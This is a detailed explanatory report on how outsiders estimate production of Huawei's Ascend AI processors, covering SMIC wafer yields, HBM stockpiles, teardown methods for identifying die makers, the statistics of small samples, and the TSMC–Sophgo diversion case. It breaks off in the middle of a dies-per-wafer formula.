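# Hardware Teardowns and Yield Estimates for China's Domestically Produced AI Chips

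## What is being estimated, and what outsiders can see

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs a line of processors called Ascend for training and running AI models. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, now manufactures silicon for them. Neither company publishes how many it makes, so outside researchers use indirect evidence to estimate how much AI computing hardware China can make by itself. Most of that evidence concerns Huawei, which has the largest share of the Chinese market among domestic designers, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that models Huawei's output.

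US export-control officials need these estimates to judge whether their restrictions hold back Chinese production. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) suggests that Congress could direct the Commerce Department to report on whether Chinese firms can make advanced chips at consistent quality and scale. Governments that want to judge a rival's AI programme without access to its data centres rely on the same estimates.

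The number of Ascend processors Huawei sells in a year can be well above the number China could have made by itself, because a processor sold in China may contain foreign parts. One that analysts took apart held logic silicon from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

### From wafer to finished processor

Chips are made on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. The factory prints the same circuit many times on a wafer, then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. The dies that do the arithmetic are called logic dies. Some of them have fatal defects, and the share good enough to use is the die yield. A large die is more likely to have a defect than a small one. Epoch AI puts the maximum die size at about 850 mm², so designers who want more silicon in one product place several dies side by side.

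A logic die needs fast memory to supply it with data. AI processors mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies, and suppliers count it in stacks. In the last stage, packaging, a manufacturer mounts logic dies and memory together on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. The result is one finished processor, or unit. The packaging yield is the share of these assemblies that work. A failure is expensive because the good dies and memory in the package are lost too.

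Different companies control these steps. Huawei designs the chips. TSMC of Taiwan, the world's leading contract chipmaker, used to make the logic dies, lawfully until 2020 and later for shell companies acting for Huawei. SMIC makes them now. The memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, and XMC, a smaller Chinese firm, are building up their own HBM production.

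News reports often use "chip" for both a die and a finished unit, which can double or halve a count. Much of the public detail about Huawei's supply comes from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its figure of more than 2 million "AI chip dies" from TSMC corresponds to about 1 million of the processors Huawei was then selling, before packaging losses.

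### The Ascend processors

Four products matter for the count. The Ascend 910B has a single logic die of about 666 mm² and, according to Epoch AI, 64 GB of HBM.

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, combines two 910B dies in one package with 128 GB of HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists it at up to 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly the level of Nvidia's 2022 H100. Huawei connects up to 384 910Cs into one machine, which it calls a SuperPoD.

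The Ascend 950PR was due in the first quarter of 2026. Huawei built it for prefill, the stage at which a model reads its input, which takes a lot of arithmetic and comparatively little memory traffic. In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's Eric Xu (2025) called the chip's memory a proprietary low-cost HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is probably something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type, rather than HBM, partly because a purported image of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies. If so, outsiders can't use a count of HBM stacks to put an upper limit on how many 950PRs Huawei can build. The product on sale also differs from the roadmap. Epoch AI gives the 950PR 128 GB of memory and 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, while TrendForce, relaying a Chinese outlet, reports 112 GB and 1.4 terabytes per second for the accelerator card built on it.

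The Ascend 950DT combines the same logic silicon with 144 GB of faster memory, which runs at 4 terabytes per second. Huawei aims it at training and at decode, the stage when a model generates its answer. It also comes in a 96 GB version, which Epoch AI assumes is the one shipping in 2026. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the first cluster built on the 950DT began operating in mid-November 2026.

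Epoch AI estimates that each 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm², compared with two of about 665 mm² in the 910C. It argues that Huawei could no longer count on TSMC, so it chose dies small enough for SMIC to make at a tolerable yield.

### The US controls

Four dates explain why the supply chain looks as it does.

- September 2020: Huawei loses access to TSMC. A US rule of May 2020 had extended American licensing to any firm, in any country, that used US technology or equipment to make chips for Huawei.
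- October 2022: The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the tools for making them. SMIC has had to expand under these limits ever since.
- December 2024: A country-wide control on HBM cuts off legal purchases from South Korea. According to CSIS, word of the plan had reached the press in August, which gave Chinese buyers months to stock up.
- January 2025: The "Foundry Rule" moves advanced chip production for outside customers to a list of approved firms, in order to stop Chinese designers from reaching TSMC through shell companies.

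### The accounting identity

Nearly every estimate of Ascend production amounts to two lines of arithmetic, whether or not its makers write them down:

> Usable logic dies = TSMC dies held + (SMIC wafers × dies per wafer × die yield)
>
> Units = the smaller of (usable dies ÷ dies per unit) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per unit), × packaging yield

Huawei can use its stock of TSMC dies only once, while SMIC continues to make new dies. To estimate what China can produce unaided, an analyst excludes the TSMC dies and counts only Chinese-made memory.

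A hypothetical case from CSIS shows how wafer capacity, die yield and packaging yield determine output. If SMIC gave 50,000 wafers a month to the 910B die, at about 80 dies per wafer, it would make 4 million dies. At a die yield of 20 percent, 800,000 would work fully, enough for 400,000 units of the 910C, which uses two dies each. If 75 percent of those survived packaging, SMIC's wafers would yield 300,000 finished processors a month. CSIS does not expect SMIC to do this, since Huawei also needs those wafers for phones, laptops and network equipment, and SMIC has other customers.

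A 910C with 128 GB of memory needs eight of the 16 GB stacks that Chinese firms stockpiled, so 400,000 assemblies a month would use 3.2 million stacks. Epoch AI estimates that the whole Chinese stockpile from before the December 2024 controls was roughly 13 million stacks, which would have lasted about four months at that rate. After that, memory would limit output, and a better yield at SMIC would add unused dies but no processors. An estimate based on wafers alone therefore gives only an upper bound on Huawei's production.

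When several products are on sale, an analyst has to apply the identity to each one. The 950PR and the 950DT draw on the same supply of logic dies. Memory stacks are not interchangeable either. The older 16 GB stacks fit the 910C, but the 96 GB version of the 950DT needs four 24 GB stacks.

The terms differ a good deal in how well anyone outside can know them.

| Term | Where the number comes from | Example |
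|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies held | Unnamed government officials | More than 2 million 910B dies (CSIS) |
| SMIC wafers for Ascend | Unnamed industry sources for total capacity; a modelling assumption for Ascend's share | A target of 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025 (CSIS) |
| Dies per wafer | Geometry, once the die's area is known | About 80 for the 910B die (CSIS) |
| Die yield | Unnamed sources, or a model | 20 percent for the 910B die at SMIC (CSIS) |
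| Dies per unit | Observation of an opened processor | Two in the 910C |
| Memory stacks | A model of stockpiles, smuggling and new production | Roughly 13 million stockpiled in China (Epoch AI) |
| Stacks per unit | Observation, or published memory capacity | Eight of 16 GB in the 910C |
| Packaging yield | Unnamed industry sources, or an assumption | 75 percent (CSIS); 80 percent (Epoch AI) |

Outsiders can directly observe only the quantities that describe a single processor. Anyone who gets hold of a 910C can open it and count the dies. The scale of production depends on the number of wafers and stacks and the share of them that are good, and figures for these come from anonymous sources or from models that rely on such sources. These estimates can differ widely. In February 2025 the Financial Times, citing two anonymous people, put SMIC's yield on AI chips at about 40 percent, twice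 the figure in the CSIS study. CSIS's own industry sources rejected the higher figure, and CSIS suggested that it might include dies that work at reduced performance, in which case the dispute is partly about which dies count as usable.

The smuggling part of the memory term is even weaker. Epoch AI treats unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors as sales of smuggled HBM, and converts the excess revenue to gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative and advises readers to treat it as a scenario.

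### Capacity, production, shipments and stock

Figures for Chinese AI chips may refer to any of four quantities. Capacity is what a factory could process, and analysts usually state it in wafer starts per month. Production is the number of units finished over a period. Shipments are the units sent to customers, and installed stock is all units in place on a given date, including those from earlier years.

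Treating capacity as production overstates output when a factory is expanding. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that CXMT's wafer starts for HBM will rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI treats both figures as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a processor, so processors finished in 2026 would contain memory from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If wafer starts grow linearly, and CXMT was already starting 5,000 a month in August 2025, those wafers would total about 110,000, compared with 360,000 for twelve months at 30,000 a month.

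Huawei's production and shipments should be closer to each other at present, because customers want more than it can supply. In 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (2026), a press meeting transcript that the Chinese outlet Jiemian published in October, Xu says that Huawei supplies whatever it can produce and wants its suppliers to expand faster. He also says that Ascend has probably overtaken Nvidia in market share in China, based on the data Huawei could gather. That share can't be converted into a number of units without the size of the market.

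Huawei does publish counts of installed machines. In September 2025 Xu reported more than 300 SuperPoDs built on the 910C. A year later the company put the number at more than 1,000 (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). At 384 processors each, the increase of about 700 machines would take some 270,000 units of the 910C. This figure is a useful but loose check on an estimate. Huawei says "more than" for the machines and "up to" for the processors in each, so the product is neither a minimum nor a maximum, and it excludes every 910C installed in some other form. Units installed in SuperPoDs this year may also have been packaged last year.

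The 950 series is harder to estimate, even roughly. In September 2026 Huawei said SuperPoDs with the 950 had entered commercial use. In the 界面新闻 transcript, Xu says the 950DT machines were still in testing, with volume supply to follow around the turn of the year. The two statements are consistent if the machines already in use contain the 950PR, which Huawei had planned to sell in SuperPoD servers from the start. Xu gave no figure for the 950PR either, saying only that the quantity on the market was not large.

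## Taking an Ascend processor apart to find who made it

Estimates of Ascend production count dies from TSMC and dies from SMIC separately, but nobody can tell them apart by looking at a finished processor. To learn which company made a die, a laboratory has to open the package and examine the silicon. TechInsights, an Ottawa firm that sells such analyses, produced nearly all the public findings on who made Ascend parts. SemiAnalysis has since built a competing lab in Oregon, and its first public report, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), explains the work in enough detail to follow. The report covers a Huawei phone processor, but the techniques also work on an AI processor.

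### From the package to the factory

The lab first has to get a processor and record where it came from. For its *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*, TechInsights took an original Ascend 910 from one of Huawei's Atlas 300T accelerator cards. Analysts can't tell from the card's label who made the silicon inside. They need the sample's history later, when they want to generalise from it to other processors.

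Before opening the package, engineers X-ray it. Computed tomography combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture, which lets them count the dies, estimate their size and see how high the memory is stacked. These details don't identify the maker, but the dimensions can support an identification made another way. In one phone, Ahmad and Wagner found a memory package with a CXMT part number. The die size they inferred from the X-ray was consistent with the known density of CXMT's process, about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre.

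Technicians then open the package with heat, acid or grinding. Markings on a package often include a code for the date of assembly, and Ahmad and Wagner dated the CXMT package to week 45 of 2025. The silicon inside can be much older than the package and can come from a different country. TechInsights' *Kunpeng 920 Huawei SROCV120 And ROCV135CS Advanced Packaging Quick Look Analysis* covers two versions of a Huawei server processor that contain the same silicon, but whose packages came from different countries and used different packaging technologies.

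The dies also have tiny lettering, which on a logic die usually identifies the design. TechInsights lists the original Ascend 910 die as Hi1980-RTCV100, a designation from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm. HiSilicon has other companies make its chips, so a marking like this doesn't reveal which factory made the die.

Lettering on a memory die is much better evidence of who made it, because the big memory companies make what they design. Ahmad and Wagner identified the memory in one Huawei phone as Samsung's K4L2E165YD, and their image of the die shows Samsung's "SEC" marking. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* identifies the exact SK Hynix part inside an Nvidia processor.

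HBM takes a little more work to trace, since each stack contains several memory dies on top of a base die that handles communication with the processor. The Micron stack described in TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* has twelve 24-gigabit memory dies, for a total of 36 GB. A lab that wants to know who made the memory should examine the memory dies, because a different company could have designed the base die or assembled the stack. This will matter for any processor whose memory Huawei describes as its own.

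To see the circuit on a logic die, technicians polish or etch away the wiring above it, which was fourteen layers deep in the phone processor from SemiAnalysis's teardown, and photograph what lies underneath. From the photographs they can measure the die, count its cores, and check whether two dies have the same layout. A designer who moves a chip to another factory has to redraw it to fit that factory's rules, so a layout that matches a die of known origin down to its small details suggests that the same factory made both. Without such a die for comparison, technicians can learn little from the floor plan about who made the chip.

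The strongest evidence comes from cross-sections. The lab cuts slices through the transistors and wiring that are thin enough for electrons to pass through, and images them in a transmission electron microscope. Ahmad and Wagner's closest views are about 320 nanometres wide. They cut in two perpendicular directions because wires in alternate layers run at right angles, and each cut shows only half of them properly. They used the images to measure pitches, the distances from one repeated feature to the next.

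Pitches help identify a chip's manufacturer because the manufacturing process largely fixes them in the lowest layers, whatever the chip is for. The upper layers vary from design to design and are less useful. To know what a company's process looks like, the lab needs a reference chip from a known factory. Ahmad and Wagner used the MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on its N6 process. N6 refines TSMC's older 7-nanometre process, N7, without directly shrinking its pitches, so the G99 is a fair guide to what a TSMC 7-nanometre die should look like.

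Their figures can be compared with those for N+2, the SMIC process most similar to the one TSMC used for the dies in Huawei's stockpile. Several of the N+2 values below are calculated from the percentage changes they report between N+2 and its successor.

| Feature | SMIC N+2 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 252 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer (M0) | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
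| Pitch of the next layer up (M1) | 42 nm | 57 nm |
| M1 wires per gate | 3 for every 2 | 1 for every 1 |

Measuring only the lowest wires would not distinguish the two companies, but one layer up the measurements differ by 15 nanometres, at 42 and 57. Ahmad and Wagner warn that their numbers come from a handful of cuts and are approximate. In one N6 layer they measured about 43 nanometres where they expected about 40, but an error of that size is far too small to confuse the two companies' measurements.

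The ratio of wires to gates would not be enough to identify the maker of every Ascend, though, because TSMC also used three wires for every two gates on N7+, the process it used for the original Ascend 910. To tell an N7+ die from an SMIC one, a lab would have to compare the exact pitches and other details, such as the shape of the transistor fins and the materials in each layer.

A cut can also land in the wrong place. One of SemiAnalysis's slices, which the lab had meant to take through the graphics cores, showed rows of transistors that looked like a strange new type of logic cell. A chemical map showed that the cut had gone through a neighboring block of memory. A less careful lab might have reported the memory as a new type of logic cell.

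### The 910B: a TSMC die where people expected SMIC's

Before October 2024, outsiders generally assumed that SMIC made the 910B. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington wrote that Huawei had taken at least two years to redesign the chip and make it in China. CSET thought limits on yield or capacity were the likely reason the 910B had fewer AI cores than the original 910. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, an article about die photographs published by Kurnalsalts, also attributed the chip to SMIC. The photographs showed two different designs, but a company can remove cores for many reasons, and neither CSET's reasoning nor the photographs included a measurement of the manufacturing process.

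TechInsights then found a 910B die that TSMC had made. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported this on 22 October, citing people familiar with a teardown of "at least one" of Huawei's top accelerators. TechInsights had not published its report and declined to comment, so at this stage the finding was publicly known only through a leak.

TSMC replied that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and had contacted the US Commerce Department about the matter. *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024), citing Reuters, reports that TSMC contacted the department after learning of TechInsights' discovery. Huawei said that it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rule change and that it had "never launched the 910B chip". The last statement may be true only in the narrow sense that Huawei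 had held no launch event. Bloomberg notes that the Chinese company iFlytek unveiled a server with the accelerator in August 2023, and that Baidu ordered more than 1,000 of the chips that year, by TrendForce's count.

heise online's *Surprise* listed three possible explanations: Huawei was using dies it had bought before the ban, TSMC was still making them for Huawei directly or through third parties, or SMIC had learned to copy TSMC's technology more exactly than anyone thought.

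The copying theory was the weakest. SMIC's 7-nanometre process resembles TSMC's in some dimensions, but the differences in the table are large, and TechInsights had already recognised SMIC's work in a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9000S. Old stock was more plausible. Huawei had stockpiled TSMC chips around 2020, and in late 2023, three years after deliveries stopped, it could still sell a laptop with a 5-nanometre TSMC processor. The teardown findings Bloomberg reported could not show whether the 910B die was equally old. Determining that required information from outside the lab, most of it about Sophgo, a Chinese company that had ordered dies from TSMC and passed them on to Huawei.

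### The 910C: the same die, with Korean memory

Even after this finding, not everyone accepted that Huawei's newer product also depended on TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* said that the die TechInsights had found belonged to the original Ascend 910, that SMIC made both the 910B and the 910C, and that the 910C had only one compute die. If the 910C had a single die, Huawei could not have used its TSMC stockpile for it, and every 910C sold would have counted as Chinese production.

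On 25 August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had obtained the 910C and finished its initial analyses, which it released to early-access subscribers. Its main conclusion, made public on 3 October, was that TSMC had made the logic dies in several samples. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the memory was HBM2E, an older generation of HBM, from Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another. This time TechInsights confirmed the finding in a public statement, so readers did not have to rely on anonymous accounts of a private report.

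A copy of the full Bloomberg article on a Chinese-language forum, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, includes the companies' replies. TSMC said the processor seemed to contain the same die that TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, in October 2024, and nothing newer or more advanced. It said it had since stopped making and shipping that chip, and repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions. Samsung said it followed US export rules and had no business relationship with the companies those rules list. Huawei did not respond; China was in the middle of a week-long holiday.

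TSMC's answer is the most informative of these because it supports the identification from the manufacturer's side. TSMC would hardly have explained when it stopped making the die if it thought SMIC had made it. If TSMC halted production only after the October 2024 teardown, it had presumably been making the chip until about then, so stock from before the 2020 ban can't be the whole explanation. TSMC's two statements are consistent as long as its customer was a company other than Huawei.

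The reply also matters for counting dies, because the 910B and the 910C use the same TSMC die and so draw on one stockpile. The teardown confirmed where some of those dies came from. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* treated it as confirmation that Huawei had obtained nearly three million dies, but that total rests on different evidence.

In the statements Bloomberg quoted, neither Korean company disputed that the memory was its own. Both companies spoke only about direct dealings with Huawei, so their statements could be true even if another buyer had resold the memory to Huawei. Bloomberg could not establish when or how Huawei got the memory.

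### No published teardown of an SMIC-made Ascend die

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published teardown showing an SMIC-made die in any Ascend processor. SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs and that every one contained TSMC dies, but it did not say how many they had obtained.

SMIC may still make Ascend dies. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis included dies from both TSMC and SMIC in its estimate of Huawei's production, and the industry sources behind the CSIS figures estimated SMIC's yield for the 910B die, which assumes that SMIC was making it. But these claims come from people and models. Nobody has published physical evidence of SMIC-made Ascend dies comparable to the evidence for TSMC's dies or for SMIC's phone processors.

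Labs could recognise an SMIC-made Ascend die if they had one, because they know SMIC's process well from phones. TechInsights has published a detailed analysis of the newest version of that process. So the gap is probably due to which Ascends have reached the labs. TechInsights had the 910Cs it analysed by August 2025, when Huawei still had a large stock of TSMC dies to use up. If SMIC's share grew after that, later samples would be more likely to contain SMIC dies.

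Analysts have no SMIC-made AI die to examine, so they reason from phone chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues from a teardown of the Kirin 9030 that SMIC's N+3 process won't be viable for data-centre AI chips, because such large dies would have low yields. This is a forecast about dies TechInsights had not examined. The Kirin measures about 140 mm², roughly a third of Epoch AI's estimate for each logic die in the Ascend 950.

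Cross-sections may also become less useful for identifying a die's manufacturer. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. If Hua Hong reproduces them closely, a lab will be able to tell that a die was made in China on a SMIC-type process, but not be sure whose factory made it. The lab could still distinguish Chinese dies from TSMC's, but it couldn't use cross-sections to check an estimate of SMIC's own output.

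### The Ascend 950PR

The 950PR is the most promising product in which to look for Chinese silicon, because Huawei can't build it from the TSMC dies found in the 910B and 910C. It uses the new, smaller die that Epoch AI thinks Huawei sized to suit SMIC. Huawei would have needed another hidden order to get this die from TSMC, at a time when TSMC and the US government were both looking for such orders. This is a good reason to think the dies are Chinese, but the evidence is circumstantial, and there appears to be no published cross-section to confirm it.

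The closest thing to a physical analysis is a set of software timing tests that Shan and Patel (2026) ran on a working 950PR for *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. They had each core in turn follow a long chain of memory addresses and timed every step. A core reaches some parts of the memory faster than others, depending on where it sits, so cores on the same die should show similar patterns of delay. The cores fell into two groups by pattern, which matched the two dies Shan and Patel had worked out by other means. They also made one core generate heavy memory traffic and checked which others slowed down, to find out which cores share hardware.

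These results support Epoch AI's count of two logic dies per unit. They can't show which factory made the dies, because well-made TSMC and SMIC dies with the same design could behave identically in a timing test.

Shan and Patel also report that the 950 series comes in many versions with different core counts, cache sizes and memory. The 950PR they tested had 128 GiB of memory and 28 of the larger compute cores, which multiply matrices. They attribute much of this variety to defects and weak performance in both the dies and the memory, with Huawei pairing weaker dies with weaker memory so that it can sell more of what it makes. If that is right, a teardown of one 950PR could be misleading about the others. Selling weaker dies also affects what counts as a good die, because one that fails the top specification may still end up in a cheaper version.

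The type of memory remains in dispute. Shan and Patel describe it as HBM, as Huawei does, and the monitoring software on their test machine lists 131,072 MB under the heading "HBM-Usage". That heading is weak evidence, because it belongs to a general tool for Ascend processors and Huawei may have kept it from earlier models. The purported image of the chip that helped raise Epoch AI's doubts isn't much stronger evidence, since its origin is uncertain.

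A teardown could quickly identify the memory in an Ascend processor. An X-ray would show whether the memory sits beside the logic in tall stacks on a shared interposer, as HBM does, or in ordinary memory packages. The markings on the memory dies would then give a good idea of who made them. Ahmad and Wagner wrote in June 2026 that future teardowns would cover Ascend chips, but gave no date.

### What a handful of samples can show

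One well-analysed sample is enough to prove that something exists. TechInsights' work establishes that Huawei built 910Cs with TSMC dies and Korean memory, and would do so even if the firm had opened only one of each kind. Likewise, a single SMIC-made die in an Ascend would prove that SMIC makes at least some Ascend dies.

Estimating production takes more than that, because an analyst needs to know what share of Ascends contain TSMC dies. Suppose a share *q* of all units contain dies from some other maker, and a lab draws *k* units at random. The chance that every one of them holds TSMC dies is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

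> (1 − q)^k = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If 78 percent of all 910Cs held SMIC dies, a lab that opened two would still find only TSMC dies about one time in twenty, because 0.22 squared is about 0.05. Finding only TSMC dies in two units therefore puts the upper limit on the SMIC share at 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

| Units opened, all with TSMC dies | Highest share from another maker, at 95 percent confidence |
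|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 2 | 78 percent |
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |

Bloomberg does not say how many 910Cs TechInsights opened, but it must have been at least two, because the Samsung and SK Hynix memory came from different samples. If it opened only two, SMIC could have supplied most of the 910Cs on the market and the teardown findings would still be consistent with that. Two random units would put about the same limit on SMIC's possible share whether Huawei sold ten thousand processors or a million.

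Each 910C has two logic dies. If Huawei picks them independently, two samples amount to four draws, and the limit falls to 53 percent. But it would be natural to take both dies from the same batch, and then opening the second adds almost no information.

Two samples are too few to estimate each memory supplier's share with any precision. One 910C had Samsung memory and the other had SK Hynix, so the standard 95 percent interval for Samsung's share runs from about 1 percent to 99 percent. If TechInsights had opened only one 910C, it would have found no sign of the second supplier. Ahmad and Wagner similarly found memory from both CXMT and Samsung in the units they obtained of a single Huawei phone model.

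All these limits assume random sampling, but the real samples aren't random. Huawei sells Ascends to data-centre operators, so a lab gets whatever it can find, and Bloomberg doesn't say in its articles where TechInsights found its samples. Processors from one server may well contain dies from the same delivery. If ten units all came from a single batch, an analyst would learn about as much from them as from one unit, and the limit would be 95 percent instead of 26 percent.

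The timing of a purchase can bias the result in either direction. A lab that buys early gets what Huawei had in stock at launch. For the 910C, that stock probably skewed towards TSMC dies, so early samples may overstate TSMC's share over the product's whole life. China placed TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process*. The firm analysed a new Huawei phone chip afterwards, but phones are much easier to buy than data-centre processors.

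Because Huawei packages old dies, a teardown also can't show when a foreign supplier last delivered them. A 910C that left the factory in 2026 with a TSMC die inside would not show that TSMC was still supplying anyone on Huawei's behalf. To show that, an analyst would have to find a die that TSMC could not have made before October 2024, such as a new design, and TSMC says the 910C contained no such die.

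Outsiders have to take much of this work on trust. TechInsights sells its full reports to subscribers, and neither Bloomberg article includes the pitches or images behind its conclusion about TSMC. Without a subscription, readers can't check the match for an Ascend die as they can for a phone chip using Ahmad and Wagner's published measurements. For the 910C, TSMC's own reply makes up for much of this. SMIC hasn't given comparable confirmation for any Ascend, so a future claim to have found an SMIC die in one would depend more on measurements that others can inspect.

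## Counting the dies Huawei obtained from TSMC

TSMC hasn't published how many Ascend dies it made, so outsiders have had to estimate the number from leaks, analysts' models and the reported value of one customer's orders.

### The order from Sophgo

That customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with a company that designs bitcoin-mining hardware. The die Sophgo ordered from TSMC matched the one in the 910B, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The House Select Committee on China (2026) says Sophgo ordered the dies as if they were its own products and then passed them to Huawei, and it dates this diversion to 2023 and 2024.

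Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* points out that a contract chipmaker receives a finished design and can't tell who developed it or who will use the chip. It argues that Sophgo's order should probably have raised alarms anyway, because a die with tens of billions of transistors is very expensive to develop and Sophgo was little known. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, said in the Reuters report that TSMC should not have made the design for any company headquartered in China, because it was for AI.

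Heim's point matters legally because US rules not only bar TSMC from supplying Huawei but also require a licence for certain advanced chips made for any Chinese customer. TSMC could therefore have broken that requirement without knowing that Huawei was involved.

The arrangement ended in October 2024. On the 18th, four days before Bloomberg reported on the teardown, Fortune (2024) published TSMC's response to a report that US officials were looking into its work with Huawei. After TechInsights' finding, TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China any AI-capable chips of 7 nanometres or below. In January 2025 the department added Sophgo to the Entity List, the trade blacklist that already included Huawei. The department's reasons for listing 16 companies that month included a "risk of diversion to Huawei", according to JD Supra's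 *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*.

Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. It also said it had given TSMC evidence that it was not involved in the matter, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

TSMC came closest to confirming the diversion in its 2024 annual report. It wrote that it had told US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that one type of chip it made for a customer might have reached a restricted entity. It named neither the customer nor the entity and gave no quantity. The mention of a single type of chip fits the teardown evidence that the 910B and the 910C contain the same die.

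### Where the US case stands

Reuters' sources said the Commerce Department's investigation could end in a penalty of $1 billion or more. Export rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a penalty of that size would require orders worth at least $500 million.

As of April 2025, the department had taken no public action. It usually opens such a case with a proposed charging letter, which lists the dates and value of the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. A published letter would be very useful for counting dies because it would put an official value on the shipments.

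As of early December 2026, neither TSMC nor the department appears to have announced a fine or a settlement, though some accounts have implied otherwise. Eight days after the Reuters report, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, said that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion". In December the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable", but cited only the Reuters report about a possible fine. By August 2026 the committee was again describing the $1 billion penalty as "potential".

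A statement from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) on 16 November also suggests that the case is still open. It concerns a different investigation, but the departments used it to promote their record on chip smuggling, citing 17 people charged and an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties across export-control cases. They did not mention TSMC, and they probably would have if it had been fined a billion dollars.

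If TSMC is fined, analysts won't be able to calculate the value of the dies by halving the fine, because companies often settle for much less than the maximum. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over more than $1.1 billion of hard drives shipped to Huawei, or about 27 cents per dollar of sales. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (Morales, 2026) reports a settlement at 50 cents per dollar. At those rates, the fine for $500 million of dies would be between about $140 million and $250 million.

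### The published counts

CSIS published the lowest count, more than 2 million dies, in March 2025 and attributed it to government officials. In April, Heim told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design, and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. A week later, Patel and colleagues gave a count of 2.9 million, and by September SemiAnalysis was writing that Huawei had received more than 2.9 million.

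"More than 2 million" dies is consistent with 2.9 million, but using 2 million as the count leaves out 900,000 dies, which would be enough for 450,000 units of the 910C.

Part of the gap could exist because the sources counted different things. Heim's figure is for chips TSMC made, while SemiAnalysis's is for dies Huawei received. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo while Sophgo was still a customer, so some finished dies may never have left Taiwan. If both figures are right, TSMC delivered nearly all of the dies it made.

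The three counts are probably not independent. The officials who spoke to CSIS may have had good information, because TSMC had been answering the authorities' requests for documents since October 2024. The Reuters report doesn't explain how Heim arrived at nearly 3 million. SemiAnalysis attributes its number to its own data-centre model, but the number is almost the same as Heim's and came out eight days later. The two could have a common source, or one could have informed the other. It is safest to treat the three counts as two pieces of evidence, a minimum from officials and an estimate from analysts of just under 3 million.

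Later mentions in Congress add no new information. The House committee cited the Reuters report with Heim's estimate for its figure of nearly three million chips in December 2025, and SemiAnalysis for its reference to "millions" of dies in August 2026. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) used the vaguer phrase "potentially millions" in July 2026.

### Checking the count against the price

The reported value of Sophgo's orders allows a rough test of the 2.9 million figure. Patel and colleagues put it at about $500 million for 7-nanometre wafers. To compare that with the number of dies, an analyst first has to know how many dies fit on a wafer. The standard approximation is:

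> Dies per wafer ≈ (π × d²) ÷ (4 × S) − (π × d) ÷ √(2 × S)

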